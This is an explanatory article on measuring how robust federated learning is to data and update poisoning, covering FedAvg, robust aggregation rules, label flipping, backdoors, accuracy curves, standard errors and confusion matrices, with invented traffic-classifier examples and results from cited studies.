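# Measuring the robustness of federated learning to poisoning with accuracy, confusion matrices and relative feature importance

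## How federated learning works and how poisoning can damage it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with their many owners. Each owner, or client, trains the shared model on its own records and sends a central server only an update, which is the resulting change to the model. The server combines the updates into a new shared model, called the global model, and the process repeats. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the term at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, because the photos and typed text on them would make good training data but are private and often too bulky to collect. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) lists later uses, including Google's keyboard, Apple's Siri and credit-risk prediction at the Chinese bank WeBank.

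The same arrangement lets a client poison the global model, which means corrupting training data or updates so that the model learns something wrong. Researchers judge the damage mostly by overall accuracy, confusion matrices and attack success rate, and a few also look at relative feature importance. No single measure shows every kind of damage, because the damage depends on how an update enters the model and what the attacker is trying to achieve.

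### One round of training

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) divides a training round into five steps. The server selects clients. They download the current global model. Each client trains it on local data, usually for a few passes. The server then collects and combines the updates, and applies the result to the global model. On phones, training typically takes 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days.

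The formula for combining updates is the aggregation rule. The standard one is Federated Averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan and colleagues proposed in the same paper that named the field. A model is a long list of numbers, its parameters. Write $w_t$ for the global model at the start of round $t$, and suppose that $K$ clients take part. Client $k$ holds $n_k$ training examples, the clients together hold $n$, and local training turns $w_t$ into $w_{t+1}^k$. The new global model is the average of the local ones, weighted by the amount of data behind each:

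$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

The weights add up to one, so the server can just as well average the updates $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$ and add the result to the old model:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, \Delta_k$$

In a made-up example, a parameter has the value 2.0, and three clients hold 600, 300 and 100 examples. Their training changes it by +0.4, +0.2 and −0.1 respectively. The average, weighted by number of examples, is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × (−0.1) = 0.29, so the new value is 2.29. The server does this calculation for every parameter, and the larger of the two digit recognisers that McMahan and colleagues used has 1,663,370 of them.

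If the smallest client sends −10 instead of −0.1, the average becomes 0.24 + 0.06 − 1.0 = −0.70, and the parameter drops to 1.30. A client with a tenth of the data has reversed the direction of learning, and a more negative value would have pushed the parameter even further. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point, that a single malicious client can manipulate a FedAvg model arbitrarily.

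Averaging whole models can work well or badly depending on their starting parameters. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit recognisers on 600 images each. Their average was a poor model when the two started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same parameters, it did better on the full training set than either model alone. FedAvg avoids the first case because every client in a round starts from the same global model.

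### Few clients or very many

Avent and colleagues distinguish two kinds of deployment. In cross-silo deployments, about 2 to 100 organisations, such as hospitals or banks, train together. They are almost always available, and most take part in each round. Cross-device deployments use up to ten billion phones or other devices. The server picks perhaps 50 to 5,000 for a round, at least one in twenty of those may drop out, and each device will probably take part only once.

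An attacker with one client could therefore have enormous influence among a few organisations, but perhaps negligible influence among millions of phones. Random selection also interrupts an attack over time. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the server picks a tenth of the clients each round, the chance of a particular client being picked five rounds in a row is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000.

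### Different data on every client, and a server that cannot look

Client data sets differ, and the field calls such data heterogeneous or non-IID (not independent and identically distributed). Avent and colleagues list several ways this happens:

- One client may hold far more data than another.
- The mix of classes may vary: kangaroos turn up in Australia and in zoos.
- The inputs may vary, as when people write the same word with a different slant.
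- The same class may look different from place to place, like parked cars under snow.
- People may attach different labels to the same input.

Most simulations of heterogeneity vary only the mix of classes across clients. Heterogeneity makes poisoned updates harder to detect, because an honest client with unusual data also sends an unusual update.

The server cannot check the clients' data for poisoning, because federated learning is designed to keep raw data from it. Updates do leak some information about that data. In *Federated Art Chase*, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) recovered the complete set of labels in a small private batch from one client's update, after a single training step on the last layer of an image model. But these are the labels the client trained with, and the server cannot tell from them whether they were correct. Some systems also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic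 technique that hides individual updates from the server.

When the server receives individual updates, it can test each client's model. *BRFID* (Muallem, Kausar and colleagues, 2026) simulated three clients that jointly detect network intrusions. One client reversed the labels on a random 60% of its training examples, and its own model's accuracy on a shared test set fell from 99.96% to 84.33%. The combined model was barely affected, largely because it took a majority vote over 200 honest decision trees and 100 corrupted ones, whereas FedAvg would have averaged parameters. Testing each client's model can catch crude damage, but it would not expose a client whose model errs only on inputs missing from the test set.

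The more common response is to replace the average with a robust aggregation rule, one that tries to limit the influence of bad updates. In the case above, with updates of +0.4, +0.2 and −10, the main ideas work like this:

- The median takes the middle value of each parameter, here +0.2.
- The trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest values and averages the rest, which here also leaves +0.2.
- Norm bounding shrinks any update that exceeds a set length. With a limit of 0.5, the −10 becomes −0.5 and the weighted average comes to +0.25.
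- Krum keeps one client's whole update, the one that lies closest to its nearest neighbours, and discards all others.
- FLTrust, the rule that Cao and colleagues proposed, needs a small clean data set at the server. The server trains on it, gives each client's update more weight the closer its direction is to the server's own, gives no weight to updates that point the opposite way, and rescales them all to the same length.

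All of these rules except FLTrust judge an update by its size or its distance from the other updates, so a client with rare but genuine data can lose its influence on the model along with the attacker. Platforms have been slow to adopt any of these rules. Chen and colleagues surveyed fourteen federated learning platforms and found that three offered a robust rule.

### What the attacker changes and what the attacker wants

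In data poisoning, an attacker who controls a client corrupts its training examples, and the client then trains normally. In update poisoning (often called "model poisoning"), the attacker alters the client's update directly. Update poisoning is more powerful because the attacker can send any update that corrupted data would produce, and *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that a directly written update need not match anything ordinary training would produce.

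Researchers disagree about how much data poisoning achieves by itself. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review, cites work in which averaging dilutes wrongly labelled data until they have little effect. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) found data poisoning completely ineffective in the cross-silo setting, even against plain averaging, though they tested only attacks meant to lower overall accuracy.

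Researchers use different terms for the attacker's aim. They agree that untargeted poisoning is meant to make the model worse on all inputs, but they differ on targeted and backdoor attacks. Avent and colleagues use the two terms for the same thing, Khan and colleagues treat backdoors as one kind of targeted attack, and Shejwalkar and colleagues list the two separately. Listing them separately is more useful for measurement, because an attack on a whole class and an attack on inputs with a special mark show up in different measurements.

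Data poisoning and update poisoning can each serve any of these aims. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) observe in *SoK*, a benchmark of attacks and defences, that update poisoning is mostly untargeted and data poisoning typically targeted, but that describes the attacks researchers tend to build. Testers are concerned with the resulting model, for which there are three main cases.

The first kind of damage is a stalled or degraded model. According to *FAROS* (2026), untargeted attacks either keep training from converging or lower overall performance. Cao and colleagues report a drastic case, in which an attack built specifically against Krum raised a digit recogniser's error rate from 10% to 90%, the rate expected from random guessing among ten digits. The damage can also be mild. A model may just stop improving early, and nobody would suspect an attack without knowing how good the model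 should have become.

In a label-flipping attack, some clients train on examples of one class labelled as another, so the model learns that class wrongly. *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2025) studies an attacker who relabels malicious traffic as benign so that the detector misses real attacks. After training, the attacker doesn't need to alter the inputs. The model may misclassify any ordinary example of the relabelled class, though the attack may barely affect the other classes.

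A backdoored model has learned to assign inputs with a certain mark or property, the trigger, to a target class that the attacker chose. It behaves normally on all other inputs. The trigger may be an artificial pattern added to the input or a property that some inputs already have. Avent and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies all green cars as birds. They also warn that backdoor and untargeted attacks can overlap, since a backdoor whose trigger occurs in every test example is in effect an untargeted attack.

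### Robustness as a comparison between runs

*Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) defines robustness as a system's ability to remain unaffected by threats, or to recover from them automatically, while performing reliably. Judging whether a system is unaffected requires a baseline, which a score from a single training run doesn't provide. Cao and colleagues use plain FedAvg with no attack as the baseline. Their defence should match it when all clients are honest, which they call fidelity, and also when some are not, which they call robustness. Testing both takes four runs: one with neither attack nor defence, one with only the attack, one with only the defence, and one with both.

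Perifanis and Pavlidis carried out all four. Ten clients trained a model over 50 rounds to recognise ten kinds of sketch. In the attacked runs, three of the clients planted a backdoor that made the model label sketches with a small white pattern in the corner as donuts. The table shows the share of marked non-donut sketches that the final model classified as donuts.

| | No malicious clients | Three of ten malicious |
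|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.42% | 21.87% |
| FLTrust | 0.47% | 1.76% |

The top row shows the damage, the right-hand column shows how much of it the defence prevented, and the bottom row shows what still got past the defence. Without an attack, accuracy on unmarked sketches was 97.64% for plain averaging and 97.62% for FLTrust, so the defence barely reduced accuracy here.

Leaving out the run without a defence can make a defence look effective when the attack itself failed. In another test by the same researchers, five of the ten clients labelled their circles as donuts. The final model misread only 0.6% of circles under FLTrust, but it also misread 0.6% under plain averaging, which has no defence. The five clients held just 21.4% of the circle drawings, too few for the attack to work. When a different set of three clients, holding 64.3% of the circles, made the same attack, the model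 misread 12.6% of circles under plain averaging and 0.8% under FLTrust.

Papers can most easily skip testing a defence without an attack, but this test shows that some aggregation rules greatly reduce accuracy on their own. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared rules this way on an image-classification task with heterogeneous data across 1,000 clients. Plain averaging and the trimmed mean both reached 86.6% accuracy, and the median reached 84.2%. Krum, which discards all updates but one, reached 46.9%, a bigger loss than many attacks cause.

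### An invented example: sorting network traffic

In this invented example, several companies jointly train a classifier of network traffic with plain FedAvg. It labels each flow (the exchange between two machines over one connection) as normal traffic, a scan (someone probing a network for weak points) or a break-in. The server keeps a clean test set of 1,000 correctly labeled flows, of which 800 are normal, 150 are scans and 50 are break-ins.

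The classifier exists in four versions. One comes from a run without an attack, and the other three come from runs with an attack and no defence:

- The clean version learned from honest clients only.
- The stalled version stopped improving well short of the clean one, because malicious clients kept sending updates that held it back.
- The label-flipped version learned from some clients that break-ins are normal traffic.
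- The backdoored version labels a scan or a break-in as normal whenever one flag field in the flow's record holds a certain value.

None of the 1,000 test flows contains that value, so a tester has to write it into copies of the 200 scans and break-ins to trigger the backdoor.

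## Overall accuracy, at the end of training and over the rounds

Overall accuracy is the share of the clean test set that the global model classifies correctly. If the test set holds $n$ examples $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, the accuracy of a model $f$ is

$$A(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i]$$

where the term in the sum is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Many papers call this main-task accuracy.

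Comparing the accuracy of two runs gives a measure of robustness. The accuracy drop is the accuracy without an attack minus the accuracy with one. The accuracy lost by adding a defence is the accuracy of plain averaging minus that of the defended system, both measured without an attack. The table gives the accuracy drops for the invented traffic classifier, with a standard error that the next few paragraphs explain.

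| Version | Correct flows out of 1,000 | Accuracy | Drop (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 959 | 95.9% | – | 0.6 |
| Stalled | 800 | 80.0% | 15.9 | 1.3 |
| Label-flipped | 925 | 92.5% | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| Backdoored | 958 | 95.8% | 0.1 | 0.6 |

A defence can reduce accuracy very little when there are no attackers. *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening* (Shrestha and Joshi, 2026) trained a digit recogniser with 50 honest clients and measured a loss of 0.126 points from its defence. But the measured loss depends on the assumptions built into the defence. *FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence that must be given the expected number of attackers. The main attack-free runs set that number to zero, so the defence rejected nobody, but a real server wouldn't know to choose zero. A separate check on digits, with a single seed, left the number at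 four when there were no attackers. Accuracy held steady, but the defence used all its rejections on honest clients.

### How large a difference has to be

Another thousand flows would give a slightly different score. The standard error, $\sqrt{A(1-A)/n}$, is the typical size of that variation. For the clean version it is √(0.959 × 0.041 / 1000) = 0.0063, or about 0.6 points. Roughly 95% of samples give a score within two standard errors of the true accuracy, so the clean version's accuracy on all traffic of this kind probably lies between 94.7% and 97.1%.

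The error of a difference between two scores is the square root of the sum of their squared errors. For the clean and label-flipped versions, this is 1.0 points, so the drop of 3.4 points is more than three times its error. The stalled version's drop is eleven times its error. The backdoored version classifies only one fewer flow correctly than the clean version, a drop well within the error of 0.9 points.

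This calculation is cautious because it treats the two scores as if they came from separate test sets. Both versions classify the same flows, so only the flows that exactly one of them gets right affect the difference. If the clean version alone is right on 37 flows and the label-flipped version alone is right on 3, the standard error of the drop is about √40 / 1000, or 0.6 percentage points.

None of this covers the randomness of training. In a simulation, the random seed (the number that starts a program's random choices) determines the division of data among clients, the selection of clients in each round, the starting parameters, the order of the training examples and any random steps in the attack (*Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks*, 2025). In *FedGPS* (2025), changing only the seed for the starting parameters and client selection moved accuracy by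 two points or more in some settings. Ordinary training can vary much less. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment by Picard in which the accuracy of a standard image model differed by at most half a point across 50 seeds.

A tester has to combine this variation with the sampling error, because neither more seeds nor a larger test set reduces both. If repeated runs of the traffic classifier varied by about 1 point, the combined error of one score would be roughly √(0.6² + 1.0²), or 1.2 points.

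It helps to pair the runs by using the same seed with and without the attack, taking the difference in accuracy, and repeating this for several seeds. *Solution-space heterogeneity shapes federated learning dynamics across partial differential equations* (2026) gives the 95% interval for five seeds as $\bar{d} \pm 2.776\, s/\sqrt{5}$, where $\bar{d}$ is the mean difference and $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences. Suppose the label-flipping attack lowers the traffic classifier's accuracy by 3.0, 3.9, 2.8, 4.1 and 3.2 points on five seeds. The mean is 3.4 and $s$ is 0.57, so the interval is 3.4 ± 0.7 points.

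Gwardys, Wojciechowski and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict, Feasibility, Faithfulness, Displacement*, warn that effects under one point are smaller than several artefacts of a federated simulation. Fixing the seed didn't make their runs repeatable, because the clients' replies arrived in varying order, and adding decimal numbers in a different order gives slightly different sums on a computer. They also had to fix the order of addition and the software versions.

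They also do not treat "no significant difference" as "no difference", which matters for any claim that a defence does not reduce accuracy. They chose half a point as the smallest difference worth acting on, and they call two methods equivalent only if the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely within half a point of zero. One comparison gave a difference of −0.23 points with an interval from −0.66 to +0.20, which neither shows a difference nor rules out one large enough to matter.

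### The most that accuracy can fall

Even with perfect measurement, accuracy can only register damage on inputs that the test set contains. Take two models, $f$ and $g$, that give the same answer to every input outside some set $S$. The difference between their accuracies is

$$A(f) - A(g) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(\mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i] - \mathbf{1}[g(x_i) = y_i]\big)$$

A test example outside $S$ contributes zero, because the models are either both right or both wrong. An example inside $S$ contributes −1, 0 or 1. If $n_S$ of the test examples belong to $S$, it follows that

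$$|A(f) - A(g)| \le \frac{n_S}{n}$$

So the two accuracies can't differ by more than the set's share of the test.

Break-ins make up 5% of the traffic test, so an attack that changes the model's answers only on break-ins can lower accuracy by at most 5 points. The label-flipped version lost 3.4 points, or 34 flows, which left its accuracy at 92.5%. If all 34 flows are break-ins, the attack made the model miss most of the 50 break-ins in the test set.

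The backdoor itself cannot change overall accuracy, because no test flow contains the trigger. If the poisoned training had no side effects and runs did not vary, the backdoored version would have scored exactly 95.9%. The one-flow difference must come from one of those two causes. Adding more test flows without the trigger would not change this, so testers measure backdoors by attack success rate instead.

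The stalled version's accuracy dropped by 15.9 points, which is more than the share of either break-ins (5%) or scans (15%), so the damage can't be confined to either class.

### A flat result under label flipping

The same reasoning explains why label flipping barely affected the combined intrusion detector of Muallem and colleagues. They tested four levels of poisoning.

| Labels reversed by the attacker | Accuracy of the combined model | Accuracy of the attacker's own model |
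|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.96% | 99.96% |
| 20% | 99.94% | 99.82% |
| 40% | 99.94% | 97.65% |
| 60% | 99.96% | 84.33% |

The results table lists FedAvg as the aggregation rule, but, as described earlier, the combined model took a majority vote of 200 honest decision trees and 100 corrupted ones. Even if all the corrupted trees misclassify a flow, the combined model is still right if more than 150 honest trees are right, so the attacker can only change the answer on flows that at least 50 honest trees get wrong. With honest models this accurate, such flows are rare, and accuracy can't fall by more than their share of the test flows.

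The result therefore mainly reflects voting with a two-to-one honest majority and provides very little evidence about FedAvg, under which Muallem and colleagues themselves expect measurable damage. It also comes from a single run. The attacker's own score of 84% is odd, because a client that reverses a random 60% of all its labels should learn to be wrong more often than right. The score looks more like the result of changing only attack labels to normal, since attacks make up about a fifth of the traffic.

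### Accuracy as a curve

A final accuracy of 80% can come from a run that stopped improving early, one that was still climbing when it ended, or one that stood at 94% ten rounds before. Measuring accuracy throughout training tells these apart:

- A stalled run levels off well below the run without an attack and stays there.
- A slowed run takes longer but reaches about the same level.
- A collapsed run falls to the level of guessing, or its parameters stop being valid numbers, and it doesn't recover.
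- An oscillating run keeps swinging between good and bad models.

Stalled and slowed runs look alike if training ends too soon, so a tester who suspects a stall should run more rounds.

Several numbers can summarise a curve. Rounds to target is the first round in which accuracy reaches a chosen level; *Heterogeneity-Oblivious Robust Federated Learning* (2025) uses it to compare the speed of aggregation rules. The tail average is the mean over the last few rounds, and the standard deviation over the same rounds measures how much the model still swings. The area under the learning curve averages accuracy over the whole run. If a tester records accuracies $A_0, \dots, A_m$ at rounds $t_0, \dots, t_m$, the normalised area is

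$$\frac{1}{t_m - t_0}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{A_{j-1} + A_j}{2}\,(t_j - t_{j-1})$$

The next table applies these measures to five invented runs of the traffic classifier. It lists accuracy in whole percentages every 10 rounds, from round 10 to round 80. "Tail" means the last four values.

| Run | Accuracy at rounds 10 to 80 | Final | Best | Tail average | Tail deviation | Area | First at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
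| Clean | 84, 90, 93, 95, 96, 96, 96, 96 | 96 | 96 | 96 | 0 | 94 | Round 20 |
| Stalled | 76, 79, 80, 80, 80, 80, 80, 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 0 | 80 | Never |
| Slowed | 78, 82, 86, 89, 92, 94, 95, 96 | 96 | 96 | 94 | 2 | 89 | Round 50 |
| Collapsed | 83, 89, 92, 88, 41, 15, 15, 15 | 15 | 92 | 22 | 13 | 56 | Round 30 |
| Oscillating | 82, 90, 71, 93, 68, 94, 70, 93 | 93 | 94 | 81 | 14 | 82 | Round 20 |

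The oscillating run is close to a healthy run in final accuracy, best accuracy and rounds to target. Had it ended ten rounds earlier, its final accuracy would have been 70%. Its tail average of 81% represents the run better, but the stalled run's average is nearly the same, and only the deviation of 14 points distinguishes the two. The collapsed run has a best accuracy of 92% and reaches 90% sooner than the slowed run, although the slowed run ends with a far better model.

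Real experiments produce the same disagreements. *Resilient Federated Chain* (García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues, 2026) reports the final accuracy, the best accuracy and the average over the last ten rounds. Under label flipping, plain averaging on pictures of clothing finished at 88% and peaked at 89%, close to the 91% it reached without an attack, but its average over the last ten rounds was 51%.

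On the digit data, they ran one test with attackers in a single group of clients and another with attackers in every group. Plain averaging doesn't use groups, so the two tests were the same experiment for that rule, yet its final accuracy was 11% in one and 98% in the other. Its best accuracy was at least 98% in both. The tail averages were 11% and 76%, so even the run that finished at 98% had been unstable shortly before.

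The best accuracy over the rounds is useful when a server keeps checking the model on separate validation data and deploys the best version. Choosing the best round by its accuracy on the test set just favors rounds that scored well by chance.

### Collapsed runs and seeds in recent studies

Leaving collapsed runs out of an average makes the method that collapsed look better than it is, but including them can make the average meaningless. Sun and colleagues set their rules for this in advance. They run five seeds, average the accuracy over the last ten rounds of each, and then average over the seeds that reached the end. A small number beside the result shows how many seeds finished, and a dash means there is no valid result. They never substitute the best accuracy from before a collapse.

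Readers need to know how many runs finished to interpret the tables. On a set of handwritten letters and digits, Krum averaged 71.34% accuracy under one attack, but only three of its five runs finished.

They also report a worst case for each method. For each seed, they take the lowest accuracy across seven attacks, then average these minima over the seeds. This is stricter than picking the attack with the lowest average, because different attacks may do the most damage on different seeds. On an image-classification task, their own defence averaged 77.74% under the most damaging single attack, while the average of its minima was 73.88%.

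Shrestha and Joshi average all their runs and report the spread. When 10 of the 50 clients flipped labels, FedAvg ended at 72.82% ± 32.80 over five seeds. Perhaps no run ended near 73%, since four runs near 87% and one near 14% would give almost exactly these figures. Results this scattered are easier to understand when a study lists the result for each seed.

Because the final values varied so much, they relied more on the area under the curve. FedAvg's area was 80.67%, with a standard deviation of only about 3 points, and their defence beat it by 13.38 points on average. The area is steadier to compare, but good early rounds raise it, so a run that collapses near the end keeps most of its area even though its final model is useless. They also measured accuracy only every five rounds for most of the run, which would miss swings in between.

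Even if a defence wins on all five seeds, an exact test based on the signs of the differences gives $p = 2/2^5 = 0.0625$, above the usual threshold of 0.05. This limit affected both studies, so Shrestha and Joshi put more weight on the size of the differences.

Many studies base their results on less evidence. *FedAdaVR* (2026) used one seed for most experiments because simulating hundreds or thousands of rounds takes a lot of computation, and it reports those results without a spread. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) chose the best settings for some methods on one seed and then included that seed in the three-seed average. The paper acknowledges that this makes the average optimistic.

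### Innocent causes of a stall

An accuracy curve can stall without an attack. The first comparison is with a run that has the same clients, data and settings but no attack and no defence. If accuracy stalls in that run too, the cause lies in the data or the training.

Heterogeneous data are a common cause of swings in accuracy, because clients with different data pull the model in different directions. In *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025), such data slowed training and enlarged the swings, and two robust methods failed to converge even without an attack. According to *SpectralKrum* (2025), Krum may also cause swings by switching back and forth between groups of honest clients.

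A researcher can test for this cause by dividing the same data evenly among the clients and training again. *PoCQ* (Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury, 2026) did this with 20 clients and nine classes of tissue image. With uneven data and no attack, plain averaging reached 77.57% accuracy and Krum 45.53%, a gap of 32 points. The gap shrank to 9 points with even data, so most of Krum's loss came from applying its rule to uneven data.

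A poor learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, can produce the same flat curve. Aggregation rules can change the effective rate as a side effect. The rule that Gwardys and colleagues studied produced updates up to three times as long as the plain average, so they rescaled the updates to equal length before comparing accuracy. Repeating the attack-free run at several learning rates can test whether the rate explains a suspected stall.

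Their study also includes a good example of a set-up mistake. In one experiment on pet photographs, each client dropped its last incomplete batch of images and went through its data in the same order every round, so the system never trained on about a fifth of the images. Using all the images raised FedAvg's accuracy by 6.13 points and shrank the rival rule's apparent advantage from 0.52 points to 0.07.

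If the model trains well without an attack or defence, the next step is to switch on only the defence. A defence that rejects too many honest updates leaves the model with too little to learn from. Abed and colleagues found this in two earlier defences that judge updates by their effect on accuracy. At their published settings, and with heterogeneous data, both accepted almost no honest updates after the first few rounds, and the global model stopped improving. Even at a more permissive setting, one of them, LBFL, rejected 80.8% of honest updates when there was no attack, and accuracy fell 6.6 points below plain averaging. When the data was spread evenly across clients, LBFL still rejected half of the honest updates but lost only 0.4 points, because the remaining clients could stand in for the rejected ones.

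Shrestha and Joshi explain that an honest client with unusual data may send an update that lowers accuracy when the server tests it alone but improves the model when combined with the others. Strict screening can reject such updates, so they compare each update with the median of its round and reject only extreme cases. Without an attack, their defence kept 89.9% of honest updates. Counting rejected honest updates, as both studies do, shows whether a defence is causing a stall. If the model trains well with the defence on and stalls only when the malicious clients join, the attack is the likely cause.

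## Confusion matrices and accuracy by class and by client

Overall accuracy adds up the results for all classes, and a confusion matrix keeps them apart. The matrix has a row for each true class and a column for each answer the model can give. The entry $C_{ij}$ is the number of test examples of class $i$ that the model assigned to class $j$. Correct answers lie on the diagonal, and every other cell counts one kind of mistake. (Some papers put the true classes in the columns instead.)

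Per-class accuracy, also called recall, is the diagonal entry divided by its row total $n_i$:

$$R_i = \frac{C_{ii}}{\sum_j C_{ij}} = \frac{C_{ii}}{n_i}$$

These are the matrices for the four versions of the invented traffic classifier, each tested on the same 1,000 flows.

| Version | True class | Labelled normal | Labelled scan | Labelled break-in | Per-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
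| Clean | Normal | 780 | 15 | 5 | 97.5% |
| | Scan | 12 | 135 | 3 | 90.0% |
| | Break-in | 4 | 2 | 44 | 88.0% |
| Stalled | Normal | 800 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| | Scan | 150 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| | Break-in | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Label-flipped | Normal | 782 | 14 | 4 | 97.8% |
| | Scan | 12 | 135 | 3 | 90.0% |
| | Break-in | 40 | 2 | 8 | 16.0% |
| Backdoored | Normal | 779 | 16 | 5 | 97.4% |
| | Scan | 12 | 135 | 3 | 90.0% |
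| | Break-in | 4 | 2 | 44 | 88.0% |

The clean version makes a few mistakes of every kind, most often labelling normal traffic as a scan.

The stalled version labels every flow as normal, so it detects nothing. Its accuracy of 80% is just the share of normal flows in the test set, but on an accuracy curve it would look like a mediocre detector.

The label-flipped version classifies 40 of the 50 break-ins as normal traffic, compared with 4 for the clean version. The scan row is the same in both versions, but the label-flipped version classifies two more normal flows correctly. In total, it classifies 36 − 2 = 34 fewer flows correctly, which accounts for the entire 3.4-point drop in overall accuracy.

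The backdoored model's confusion matrix differs from the clean model's by one normal flow, which the backdoored model misclassified as a scan. The matrix cannot reveal the backdoor because no test flow contains the trigger.

### Precision, F1 and averages over classes

Precision is the share of the model's answers for a class that are right, so it divides the diagonal entry by the column total. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either of them is low:

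$$P_i = \frac{C_{ii}}{\sum_j C_{ji}}, \qquad F_i = \frac{2 P_i R_i}{P_i + R_i}$$

Mean per-class accuracy is the plain average of the values $R_i$, with each class counting equally.

| Version | Overall accuracy | Mean per-class accuracy | Precision on break-ins | F1 on break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.9% | 91.8% | 84.6% | 86.3% |
| Stalled | 80.0% | 33.3% | Undefined | 0% |
| Label-flipped | 92.5% | 67.9% | 53.3% | 24.6% |
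| Backdoored | 95.8% | 91.8% | 84.6% | 86.3% |

The stalled version's mean per-class accuracy is 33.3%, the same as that of any three-class model that predicts the same class for every input. Its precision on break-ins is undefined because it never predicted one.

Precision can fall without any increase in false alarms. The clean version raised 44 correct break-in alarms and 8 false ones, while the label-flipped version raised only 8 correct ones and 7 false ones. The label-flipped version reported far fewer break-ins, but a tester who saw only its precision of 53.3% might conclude that it reported them too often.

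Measures for a rare class are also much noisier than overall accuracy. With 50 break-ins, the standard error of the clean version's 88% is √(0.88 × 0.12 / 50), or 4.6 points. The fall to 16% is far larger than that, but an attack that made the model miss three more break-ins would be hard to distinguish from chance. Much of this noise carries over to mean per-class accuracy, which has a standard error of 1.7 points here, nearly three times that of overall accuracy. Reducing the standard error for break-ins to 2 points would require about 264 of them.

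Many papers report one precision, one recall and one F1 for the whole model, and these must be averages over the classes. A macro average counts every class equally. A weighted average counts each class by its number of test examples, and then recall is the same thing as overall accuracy, because the class sizes cancel:

$$\sum_i \frac{n_i}{n} \cdot \frac{C_{ii}}{n_i} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i C_{ii}$$

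Weighted averages therefore hide damage to a rare class about as much as accuracy does. Label flipping lowers the traffic classifier's weighted F1 from 95.9% to 91.3%, but it lowers the macro F1 from 91.1% to 70.0%.

### A model with one answer

Even weighted averages can sometimes show what a broken model is doing. In *Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning*, Mapakshi, Akther and Stamp (2025) trained several kinds of model on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with a quarter of the clients malicious. In one attack, those clients sent poisoned updates in all ten rounds. Without a defence, the accuracy of a convolutional network (a common type of image model) fell from 94.49% to 9.80%, with a precision of 0.96% and an F1 of 1.75%.

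A model that guessed at random among ten digits would score about 10% on precision and F1 as well as on accuracy. The much lower precision and F1 scores here fit a model that gives every image the same label, though Mapakshi and colleagues call such accuracies essentially random.

Suppose that the label it always gives belongs to a share $p$ of the test set. For that class, recall is 1, precision is $p$ and F1 is $2p/(1+p)$. All other classes have a recall and an F1 of zero, and software usually sets their undefined precision to zero too. Weighting each class by its size gives

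$$\text{accuracy} = p, \qquad \text{precision} = p^2, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2p^2}{1+p}$$

With $p = 0.098$, these come to 0.0980, 0.0096 and 0.0175, exactly the published values. In the MNIST test set, 980 of the 10,000 images are zeros, and no other digit has that count, so the network almost certainly labelled every image as a zero.

When the malicious clients attacked only in the middle rounds, the same network ended with an accuracy of 11.45%, a precision of 15.56% and an F1 of 2.52%. A model that labelled everything as a one would score 11.35%, 1.29% and 2.31%, since the test set has 1,135 ones. The network's accuracy and F1 are close to those values, but its precision is twelve times as high, probably because it labelled a handful of other digits correctly. If a model predicts a digit only five times and is right each time, its precision for that digit is 100%, even though it misses nearly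 all the other examples.

Because accuracy equals weighted recall, comparing the two is also a quick way to check published tables. They match in all of Mapakshi and colleagues' results without a defence. With the defence, one model has a recall of 78.15% and an accuracy of 78.32%, so the two figures can't come from the same predictions and the same formula.

Average accuracy does not show which wrong labels a model predicts. In the study's label-flipping attack, malicious clients labelled each digit as the next one up, which should fill the cells just right of the confusion matrix's diagonal. The attack reduced a simple linear model's accuracy from 86.83% to 61.87%. Only the matrix could show whether the model had learned the attackers' labels or had just become worse at recognising digits.

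### Imbalanced data can make a system look robust

Khan and colleagues tested how a dominant class affects these measures. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 100 clients, the trimmed mean as the aggregation rule and an untargeted attack on the updates. They first trained on the usual balanced data, then removed 90% of the training images from every class except class 0, which left 5,000 images of class 0 and 500 of every other class.

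| Data | Measure | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Overall accuracy | 70.82% | 42.66% |
| Balanced | Accuracy on class 0 | 75.8% | 17.3% |
| Imbalanced | Overall accuracy | 68% | 48% |
| Imbalanced | Accuracy on class 0 | 86.2% | 64.3% |
| Imbalanced | Mean per-class accuracy | 52% | 27% |

Overall and mean per-class accuracy are equal on balanced data but differ widely on imbalanced data. Under attack, the system with imbalanced data had higher overall accuracy than the system with balanced data (48% against 42.66%), but its mean per-class accuracy was 27%, so it was a much worse model for most classes.

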